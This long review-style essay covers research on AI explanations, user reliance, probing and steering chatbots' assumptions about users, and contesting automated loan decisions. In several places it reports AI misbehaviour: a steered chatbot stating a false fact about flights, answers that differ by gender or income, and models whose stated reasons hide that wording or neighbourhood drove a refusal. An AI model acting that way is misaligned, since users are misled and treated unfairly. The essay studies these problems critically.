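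Verification could account for the contrast. Readers can check each step of a logical argument against the passage in front of them, whereas a verbal description of how shapes change is harder to follow. But Fok and Weld had classed explanations of logic questions among those that do not allow verification, citing the same study that supplied the expert explanations Cohen and colleagues reused. Either that classification was wrong, or explanations can help in some other way. The verification account would be easier to test if independent judges rated how checkable each explanation was before the experiment.

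The LSAT result also needs replicating, because each group had only 20 people. The paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, which looks like a copying error. I would still take the result seriously, because a difference of 24 points is large.

### Radiologists with a model's diagnosis

Experts should be better able to check an explanation because they can compare it with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others received one of three types of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

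Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The second figure is uncertain, with a range from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise the model's errors.

The study's figures only partly support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step reasoning appears to protect against wrong advice only when compared with the list of five, whose first suggestion radiologists followed in 80.0% of such cases. Its clearer advantage over the plain diagnosis was that radiologists followed correct advice more often.

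GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right instead of 75%. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. This left out cases where the format might have mattered most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so there was no complementary performance.

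### What users ask for

Few studies ask lay users directly which explanations they want from generative models. Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants valued detailed explanations and wanted sources, but seldom asked for them until the researchers showed them example prompts. Nine of the 16 thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Users could make the same mistake about Haiku's claim that it "carried the 1".

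Follow-up prompts to ChatGPT did little to improve the participants' accuracy. When they repeated their tasks with these prompts, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study said they could not fully trust the evidence documents because the researchers had removed the publishers' names to avoid bias. Some guessed how reliable a document was by whether it included statistics, even though statistics can be made up.

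Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, observed and interviewed six home-care nursing staff in Germany and interviewed six AI experts. They argue that people who act on a recommendation need to know why it makes sense, whereas traditional methods explain how the algorithm decided. For example, a nurse who sees a recommended change of dose needs the clinical reason for it, not a score of +0.15 for kidney function. The study is weak evidence about lay users of chatbots because nursing staff have professional knowledge and the researchers had derived their main categories from the literature before the interviews.

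Records of real conversations show how people respond to chatbots outside experiments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The chatbots referred to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of these answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%.

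A language model sorted the replies, and only one person checked its labels, agreeing with about nine in ten of those that marked a reply as checking or challenging. The records also leave out searches in other windows and may omit some links that users saw. But even if the true share of answers with links is several times higher, people still often read that experts agree without being able to see which experts.

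Researchers have tended to collect users' ratings instead of measuring how well users judge answers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which questionnaires mainly asked about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Such ratings don't reliably show how well people judge. Theta's users rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally, and the radiologists found every format about equally helpful although their accuracy differed between formats. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read flawed reasoning trusted the model mainly when they agreed with its verdict, and those who trusted it more noticed fewer of the errors. Ratings and accuracy did agree on the LSAT questions, where people preferred the explanations that helped them most.

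Users can also prefer responses that make them more likely to accept wrong answers. Theta's users rated responses with both an explanation and sources as the most helpful, but they accepted the fewest wrong answers when given only sources. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, so that people see what they could check before they read the explanation.

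## Showing users what a chatbot assumes about them

A chatbot's ordinary answers can depend on who is asking, unlike Theta's, which Kim and colleagues prepared in advance. Someone who asks for a holiday plan gives clues to their age, income or gender through their vocabulary and interests, and the chatbot may adjust its suggestions without telling them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that lets users see and change some of the chatbot's assumptions about them during the conversation. It does this with linear probes, a research tool that it makes available to lay users. The chatbot was Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old.

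### Reading four attributes

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given age group, gender, education or economic status. To check the labels, they used GPT-4 to predict the attribute from the text. Its predictions matched the label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for economic status, but were unreliable for education.

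At the end of each conversation, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. They used these activations to train one probe per category to distinguish that category from the others, for example older adults from everyone else. These reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

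Asking the chatbot directly worked much less well. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one such case, its middle layers favoured the right answer and the last two layers replaced it. A probe can therefore reveal information that the chatbot's reply leaves out.

Those accuracies are for invented users, who may be more stereotypical than real ones. The researchers also tested the gender probe on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Its accuracy, averaged over men and women, was 85%.

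### Writing a change back

To change an assumption, TalkTuner adds a vector to the activations while the chatbot writes its answer:

h → h + N v

Here v is the direction for an attribute, such as high economic status, and N sets the strength of the change. In their tests, Chen and colleagues used N = 8 and made the change in ten of the model's layers. They took v from a second set of probes, called control probes, which they trained on the last token of the user's message, when the model is about to answer a request instead of describing the user.

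For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the activations in opposite directions, then asked GPT-4 which answer suited which kind of user, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Economic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
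| Answers matched, using control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Answers matched, using reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

So the best direction for reading an attribute is not the best one for changing it. The researchers suggest that pushing along the reading direction produces activations unlike any the model normally has.

In one example, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its activations towards low economic status, it falsely stated that there were no direct flights. A user might welcome cheaper suggestions, but nobody benefits from a false statement about which flights exist.

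### What nineteen users noticed

TalkTuner shows its best guess for each attribute beside the chat, with a confidence percentage, and updates it as the conversation goes on. The user can click an arrow to set an attribute, for example "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then answers again.

Eleven women and eight men tried the dashboard. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard visible, and one with the dashboard and its controls.

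After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched the participants' own descriptions 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but the sample is too small to show that this gap is real. The dashboard classified one woman as a man with only some schooling after she wrote "I don't own any dresses".

Some participants were surprised that the chatbot made any assumptions about them. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many by changing the settings to see what would happen. A man planning ten days in the Maldives set his economic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

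Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. Being able to correct a mistake also increased trust, while discovering stereotypes reduced it. One woman who got better answers when the chatbot assumed she was a man said it "felt like there was an extra filter over it".

The controls made people feel they had more influence over the answers, and five said they preferred them to typing long prompts. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the dashboard in future at 6.11 and their wish to use its controls at 6.00. They were also more willing to use the full version again than the plain chatbot. The researchers randomised the tasks but apparently not the order of the interfaces, so growing familiarity may have contributed to these results. They also didn't measure whether the dashboard made people better at telling good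 answers from bad ones.

Seven participants worried about privacy, and some of them feared companies would use the inferences for targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One said a poor person might dislike having to mark themselves as poor. But another said she would rather see and adjust the chatbot's assumptions if it was going to make them anyway.

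### Newer models and a challenge to the probes

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused TalkTuner's unfinished sentence on newer models. Its probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers, but the test users introduced themselves, and some stated the attribute outright.

Probes do worse on natural conversations than on messages that contain an explicit cue about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages that opened with such a cue, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On similar messages, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. For natural conversations, the probes were scored against the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about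 the user. This target suits a dashboard, which should show what the model assumes even when the assumption is wrong.

Holmov and colleagues also developed a new way to change the assumptions. One copy of the model reads a conversation, and a second copy sees only a question about the user. Two matrices, A and B, carry information from the first copy's activation h to the second copy's activation g:

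v = A h

g → g + B v

The vector v has only 128 numbers. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers questions about the user the way the model would after reading the conversation. To change an assumption from male to female, the researchers subtract the average v for male users from the average v for female users and add the result through B.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method flipped 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. A direction computed from the ordinary activations flipped 21%, and a random direction of the same length flipped 13%. But the new method also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. TalkTuner's design assumes that its four attributes are independent. If they are linked in a similar way, a user who corrects the model's assumption about her gender may also change its assumption about her education without knowing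 it.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, raises a more basic objection. A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well someone could predict the attribute from the text alone, without the model. Garg calls that the floor, and the best possible prediction from all the available information the ceiling. The useful score is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

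A probe's high score may partly reflect the wording of a conversation, since a conversation that mentions retirement tends to come from an older person. If a program that only counts words is 94% accurate and the ceiling is 99%, a probe that scores 95% covers just a fifth of the gap. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and found that some of their claims held up against a baseline computed from the text, while others were largely explained by the text itself. Chen and colleagues argue that their probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But that rise does not show how much can be predicted from the wording alone. The objection does not affect the experiments in which changing the activations changed the answers.

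### Information that is present but unused

One man in the TalkTuner study kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed "female". The probe was wrong about him but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. The model may have used its information about gender to choose the dresses. Alternatively, something in his description of the party may have led independently to the dress suggestions and the "female" reading.

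Setting the dashboard to "male" would not settle this. If the chatbot then suggested a suit, that would show that the gender direction can change the answer. But a strong enough push along that direction might make the chatbot suggest a suit whatever had caused its original suggestion. Chen and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, because the researchers pushed the activations to opposite extremes without comparing the results with those from random directions.

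A better intervention would keep the man's words and change only the gender reading, by an amount that occurs naturally. Researchers could write a matched conversation that differs only in a cue to gender, record its activation m, and then make this change in his:

h → h + (v·m − v·h) v

The vector v has length 1, so v·h is the reading from his conversation and v·m is the reading from the matched one. If these are 3 and −1, the intervention subtracts 4v from h and leaves the components perpendicular to v unchanged. The researchers would sample many answers and repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions. They would also check that the readings for age, education and economic status stayed roughly the same.

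If dresses became much rarer in the model's answers only after the gender change, the model had used the gender information in answering him. If the answers stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence that the model had not used it.

### Clarity's named concepts

The company Guide Labs tries to avoid this problem by training a model whose outputs pass through named concepts. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the company's chatbot, Clarity, which opened as an invitation-only preview on 3 June 2026. Users can click on a passage of an answer to see the concepts behind it, then amplify or suppress a concept and compare the results. A second panel shows similar training passages, which did not necessarily cause the answer.

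The underlying model, Steerling-8B, has a vocabulary of about 33,700 named concepts, which software extracted from its training text, and roughly three times as many unnamed ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the model scores each possible token y:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ Kᵢ·W_y + Σⱼ uⱼ Uⱼ·W_y + ε·W_y

The activity kᵢ of named concept i lies between 0 and 1, Kᵢ is the concept's vector, and W_y is the token's vector. The second sum has the same form but covers unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder.

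Suppose the word "he" has a score of 3.0, of which 1.2 comes from a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". Removing that contribution lowers the score to 1.8 and multiplies the odds of "he" against any word the concept doesn't affect by e⁻¹·², or about 0.3. So the model does use an active concept, at least in this last step. The sum does not explain why the concept became active, because that happens in the ordinary layers below. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

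A concept's name may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be exact, but a user looking for gender bias would not think to suppress it.

They report four measurements for the version trained to follow instructions, the kind that Clarity uses:

| Measurement | Result | What it tests |
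|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002; lower is better | Whether the model detects the concepts that labelling software found in a passage |
| Independence loss | 2.863; lower is better | How much the named and unnamed concepts overlap |
| Concept contribution | 0.893 out of 1 | The share of the score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed |
| Concept alignment | 3.81 out of 5 | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name, as rated by a language model |

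The contribution of 0.893 includes concepts that nobody has named, so it does not mean that 89% of the output has been explained. The concept loss is an average over all the named concepts. Nearly all of them are absent from any given passage, so the loss could be low even if the model missed many of those present. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts grew from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction training.

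People who were shown the words most characteristic of a concept rated how well different names fit it. They gave the software's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This supports the software's names, but it does not test whether the panel helps anyone judge an answer.

The steering results were less impressive. Before instruction training, steering the model scored 1.148 out of 2 on a measure that combined whether the requested concept appeared and whether the text read well. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on an earlier version. The instruction-trained model was also weaker than some others of its size, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B.

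Plant and Guo make claims that go beyond these measurements. They show a description of a computer scientist that becomes gender-neutral after they suppress "Person-Role Nouns", and say this makes them more confident that the chatbot can support hiring. They don't test it on hiring, and a model that avoids "he" can still rank women lower. They also say that suppression can align a product without further training. The steering scores don't test this claim, because they measure how well the model adds a concept rather than removes one.

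### What a user could correct

TalkTuner lets users correct what the chatbot assumes about them, whereas Clarity lets them change a topic or tone in the answer. Clarity's labels describe text, and even its 38 demographic labels mark groups that a passage refers to. If "women" appeared in the panel, that would not mean the model had assumed the user was a woman.

Correcting the assumption does not necessarily correct the answer. The woman who got better advice as a man would have got worse advice by setting her gender accurately. She needed the developer to remove the difference in quality. The traveller to Hawaii could get the chatbot to show direct flights again by raising his assumed income, but he would first have to suspect that they existed.

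TalkTuner's change also applies only to the activations behind the current answers, not to the chat history. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer demographics from questions, warns that once a model writes down such a guess, other software may store it in a profile that users cannot inspect or correct. A dashboard that reads activations would not show that profile.

TalkTuner would show the grant applicant what the chatbot assumes about the council officer, because the officer is the one typing. A mistake about the applicant in the file might be grounds for reversing the refusal, but she would need to see the file to find it.

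## What evidence can overturn a loan refusal

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider three kinds of evidence strong enough to overturn an automated decision, including a mistake in the file. They argue that the explanations people usually get are too weak to do this. They analyze classifiers with fixed input fields, which allows them to prove their claims. Parts of their argument need changing when a language model reads an application written in ordinary prose.

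### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. Nobody knows y at the time, so the lender has to rely on probabilities. Let x be the applicant's features, p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ the lowest risk threshold the lender accepts. The epistemically correct decision is

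d(x) = 1 (approve) if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 (refuse)

The lender doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, which may contain errors. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 0.8 and 70% of people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct because 70% is below the threshold, but it is normatively wrong if she would have repaid. Refusal is therefore normatively wrong for 70 of every 100 people with her features.

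Both standards hold the lender to its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues don't ask whether the threshold is fair, because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. They distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds at the top:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
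|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the lender left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her features did not warrant a refusal | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchor, plus a sound intuition |
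| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to hers | LIME, plus a sound intuition |

The two lower levels give the lender little reason to change its decision, since most models make errors somewhere near almost everyone.

### One refusal and a suspicious explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 loan cases. The tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344. Her counterfactual explanation was that the tree would have approved a request for 1,382, which is 38 more.

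Most people would say that two applicants who differ so little deserve the same decision. The paper calls this a continuity rule. If the rule is right here, one of the two decisions must be wrong (Theorem 1). But the theorem doesn't show which one is wrong, and it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

For example, suppose a model uses one feature, x, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The lender's threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and receives a loan. The two are similar enough that they should get the same decision, but both should be refused because their true probabilities of repayment are below 0.5. The applicant has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would not get her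 a loan.

For the applicant who asked for 1,344, LIME's linear formula for cases like hers gave loan size a weight of +0.0614, meaning that a larger request improved her chances. This conflicts with the monotonicity rule that asking for more should never help. By Theorem 2, if the rule is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some cases close to hers.

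"Closely enough" means that the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the product of the loan size and its weight. If the model were accurate, its estimates would never rise with the size of the loan. Among functions that never rise, a flat one comes closest to a rising line, and its average squared error equals this variance. A closer fit therefore rules out an accurate model. The proof also assumes that LIME varies each feature independently and stays close to the applicant's case. Even if the model's probability is wrong, its decision may be right. If the estimate is 0.3 and the true probability is 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 leads to a refusal either way.

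An Anchor is a set of conditions that nearly guarantees the model's decision in nearby cases. For a different applicant, a simpler tree refused all 83 training cases with a loan term above 31.5 months and a low code for the state of the current account. The applicant might reply with a reason rule, such as "people with enough savings should get a loan even over a long term." Suppose 95% of the nearby cases that meet an Anchor's conditions end in refusal. Then at most 5% of all nearby cases meet those conditions and end in approval. By Theorem 3, if 8% of nearby cases meet both the Anchor's conditions and a sound rule for approval, the model must be refusing some people it should approve.

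This theorem is less damaging to applicants than the other two. If the rule covers the applicant and has no exceptions, refusing her loan was wrong, and she doesn't need an Anchor to show it. The paper's counterexample uses someone whom the rule does not cover. In practice, rules without exceptions are hard to find. A very high salary may seem a sufficient reason to lend until the lender learns of the applicant's debts.

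The example with 1,344 and 1,382 also comes from a poor model. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, so the example illustrates their logic but doesn't show how often a good model behaves this strangely.

They trace the idea of combining explanations with intuition to *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018). That article describes how people use intuition, without acknowledging it, to get from an account of what a model does to a judgement about whether it should do it. But Selbst and Barocas already found this unsatisfying. People value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that defy intuition, so a surprising pattern could be a discovery instead of a mistake. Selbst and Barocas recommended asking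 how and why the developers built the model as they did.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

The theorems assume that the applicant gets an honest and informative explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that a lender who expects a challenge has no incentive to give such an explanation. Engineers debugging their own model want to find its faults, but a lender would prefer that a refused applicant not find them.

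A lender doesn't have to lie to hide evidence from an applicant, because it can choose which explanation to give. When Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction for one person, the methods differed on which features mattered most. On the German Credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A lender could therefore tell the woman who asked for 1,344 that a longer employment record would have got her the loan, if that is true, and never mention that asking for more would also have worked.

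A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. In a test on breast cancer data, the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. Bordt and colleagues conclude that outsiders would do better to test a model's decisions directly.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, share much of this pessimism but identify an important exception. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan had she been white, with everything else the same, she has strong grounds to challenge the refusal. She can argue that it depended on her race, which the lender had no right to consider. Theorem 1 doesn't block this argument, because the argument doesn't rely on the model having misjudged her chances of repaying.

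She is unlikely to receive that counterfactual unless she asks for it, because methods designed for recourse leave out things she can't change. Even then, one counterfactual may not be enough. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, even though changing both would get her the interview or the loan. With three such features there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

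Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They would limit the number of questions, since unlimited access could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. They also distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies a reversal. The odd result for 1,382 could justify a review, even though it doesn't prove the refusal was wrong.

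### Ten models and four approvals

The first kind of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues accept comes from how developers train models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a lender trains ten models by the same process, and six would refuse the applicant while four would approve her. If refusal is the correct decision, four models are wrong. If approval is correct, six are. Either way, at least four in ten are wrong. Theorem 4 expresses this for a model drawn at random:

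P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

The estimated lower bound is min(0.4, 0.6), or 0.4. The estimate tends to be too low when there are few models. If the lender's process would produce approvals and refusals equally often, the true bound is 0.5, but estimates from samples of ten models would average about 0.38.

The 0.4 bound describes a model drawn at random before anyone knows its verdict, so it doesn't mean that this refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. The refusal is wrong only if approval was the correct decision, and counting votes doesn't show how likely that is. The bound would still be 0.4 if the lender's model had been one of the four that approved her. If all the models agreed, the bound would be zero, but they could still be wrong, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

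Freiesleben and colleagues think a split like this makes the refusal indefensible unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used. That seems too strong for some cases. If all ten estimates lie between 0.78 and 0.82 and the threshold is 0.8, she is a borderline applicant, and a lender has to set a threshold somewhere. If they range from 0.3 to 0.95, the lender's method is a poor guide to whether she will repay, and the case for reviewing the refusal is much stronger. In Huang and Grote's terms, the split is a good reason for a review, which might still end in a refusal.

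The lender could also hide the disagreement by training ten nearly identical models. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the comparison models drawn at random from all the plausible ones, without regard to the applicant's data. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the disagreement matters only as far as the officer follows the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether it affects the decisions of people who use the models.

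### Incorrect data and missing facts

An applicant has a simpler argument when the lender's data is incorrect. Suppose the lender recorded one of her debts twice. She proves the mistake, the lender runs the model on the corrected record, and the model approves her. If the model is epistemically correct, then the approval is correct and the original refusal was wrong (Theorem 5). The lender could reply that the model's result for the corrected record may be wrong, but then the lender would have to explain why it relied on the model to refuse her.

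To make this argument, the applicant has to see her record and find out what the model would decide if the record were corrected. A counterfactual explanation is a poor substitute for seeing the record. Huang and Grote imagine a woman refused a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio. If the lender tells her that any ratio below a certain figure would have led to approval, she may notice that hers is already below it. But she would miss the error if the lender chose a different counterfactual, whereas she could see it directly in her record.

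The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The accusation may have been reasonable based on the essay alone, but it no longer is once the drafts are considered. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to normative contestability, because the lender can't observe in advance whether an applicant will repay. Sometimes no such evidence exists, as when an applicant will repay only because she will win the lottery.

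Theorem 6 supports taking new facts into account. According to the theorem, a model that makes the best possible use of its data will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions when it receives additional features. But the proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and everyone in a group has an 81% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 19%. A new fact then splits the group into halves with chances of 83% and 79%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and its overall error rate rises to 48%.

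The lender is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. With those costs, the new fact slightly reduces the expected loss per applicant, from 0.76 to 0.735. This still supports considering more evidence, but the theorem should be about costs instead of mistakes.

A lender's model can seldom take an arbitrary new fact into account, so an applicant who offers one has to argue that it changes her prospects. An explanation can help her decide which facts to offer. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual shows him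 that his diagnosis matters, without proving that the prediction is wrong.

### Do explanations help people win?

People expect to need explanations when they appeal. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), an American participant called the explanation the foundation "which you base your appeal on", and another said it might show there was no reason to appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that people need explanations to build the solid arguments without which they can't meaningfully contest a decision. Their study examined how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision affect how fair it seems.

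Neither kind of result shows that explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. An experiment could test this by giving participants both right and wrong refusals, with and without explanations, and having an independent reviewer rule on their appeals. It would have to count both the wrong refusals that participants got overturned and the right ones they contested unsuccessfully, much as studies of reliance count how often people accept right and wrong answers.

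*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, including court cases and regulatory actions. Among the challenges that had ended, 101 of 109 (93%) succeeded when the challengers had at least partial access to evidence about the system, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when they had none. Settlements of $50,000 or more counted as successes.

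Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and doesn't claim that access caused the victories. The coding may also exaggerate the difference. One person classified all the cases, and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Challengers with a strong case would be more likely to meet that condition, however they got their evidence.

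An explanation of a single refusal can miss a pattern of discrimination. In one of the cases, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law found that a tutoring company's hiring software had been filtering out older applicants, and obtained a $365,000 settlement. The agency discovered the pattern by comparing results across many applicants, none of whom could have seen it in their own rejection.

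### When a language model reads the application

A lender can estimate p(x), the probability of repayment, from earlier applicants with similar incomes and debts. If the application is a letter, no earlier applicant wrote the same one, so nobody can check how often people who send exactly that letter repay. Normative correctness is still defined, because the applicant either would or wouldn't repay, but it is much harder to tell which decision her letter warranted.

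Disagreement, however, becomes easier to find, because the lender can run one model ten times instead of training ten models. The counting argument behind Theorem 4 still works, because it requires only that one decision is correct and that the run is drawn at random. If four of ten runs approve the loan, the estimated share of wrong runs is at least 40%. The lender can also reword the letter without changing the facts. Another company's model is less useful here, because the lender may have good reasons to trust its own more.

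*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how wording affects decisions on 1,000 real complaints to an American financial regulator. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, wealth and location. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether each complaint should lead to no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text.

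Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These rates are high given that few complaints received any money. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of versions and gave different decisions on 3.8% of pairs. So if one version received money, another version of the same complaint had about a 22% chance of receiving none. For GPT-5-mini, the chance was about 28%.

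Some rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites, the other in 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts probably don't explain most of them.

Averaging a model's decisions over several rewrites may do little to reduce the disagreements. When Priest rewrote each version in three standard styles and took a majority vote, GPT-4o-mini's disagreements fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't remove the variation either. GPT-4o-mini ran with this setting and still gave a different decision on 2.8% of identical texts when Priest submitted them again later. More consistent settings could also make a model repeat the same mistake, which would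 lower the measured disagreement without improving the decisions.

Agreement between different models is also weak evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 texts that Jev had graded wrongly with great confidence. When language models graded the same texts, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected from their general tendencies. A lender that asked several models for a second opinion could get the same error several times.

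The stated reasons can also hide the influence of wording. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model approved a loan application written in flawless English from someone with a credit score of 584, but refused an application with the same finances when the text contained frequent grammatical errors. The stated reason for the refusal was that the credit score was "too low to approve". An applicant who believed this might spend years improving her score when she could have corrected her grammar. A single pair of decisions could differ by chance, so she would want to submit both the original and the corrected version several times.

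Such comparisons are the free-text form of the counterfactuals that Huang and Grote recommend for cases of discrimination. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,373 of them, made with real mortgage applications. Each comparison kept the applicant's finances the same and changed only the neighbourhood's relative income, within a 10% tolerance, and its share of minority residents. Three of four small open models refused applications from minority neighbourhoods more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was mostly white.

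The fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed almost no difference in its decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. That applicant would have more objections to answer before applying again, despite having the same finances. Instructing the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably remove the disparities.

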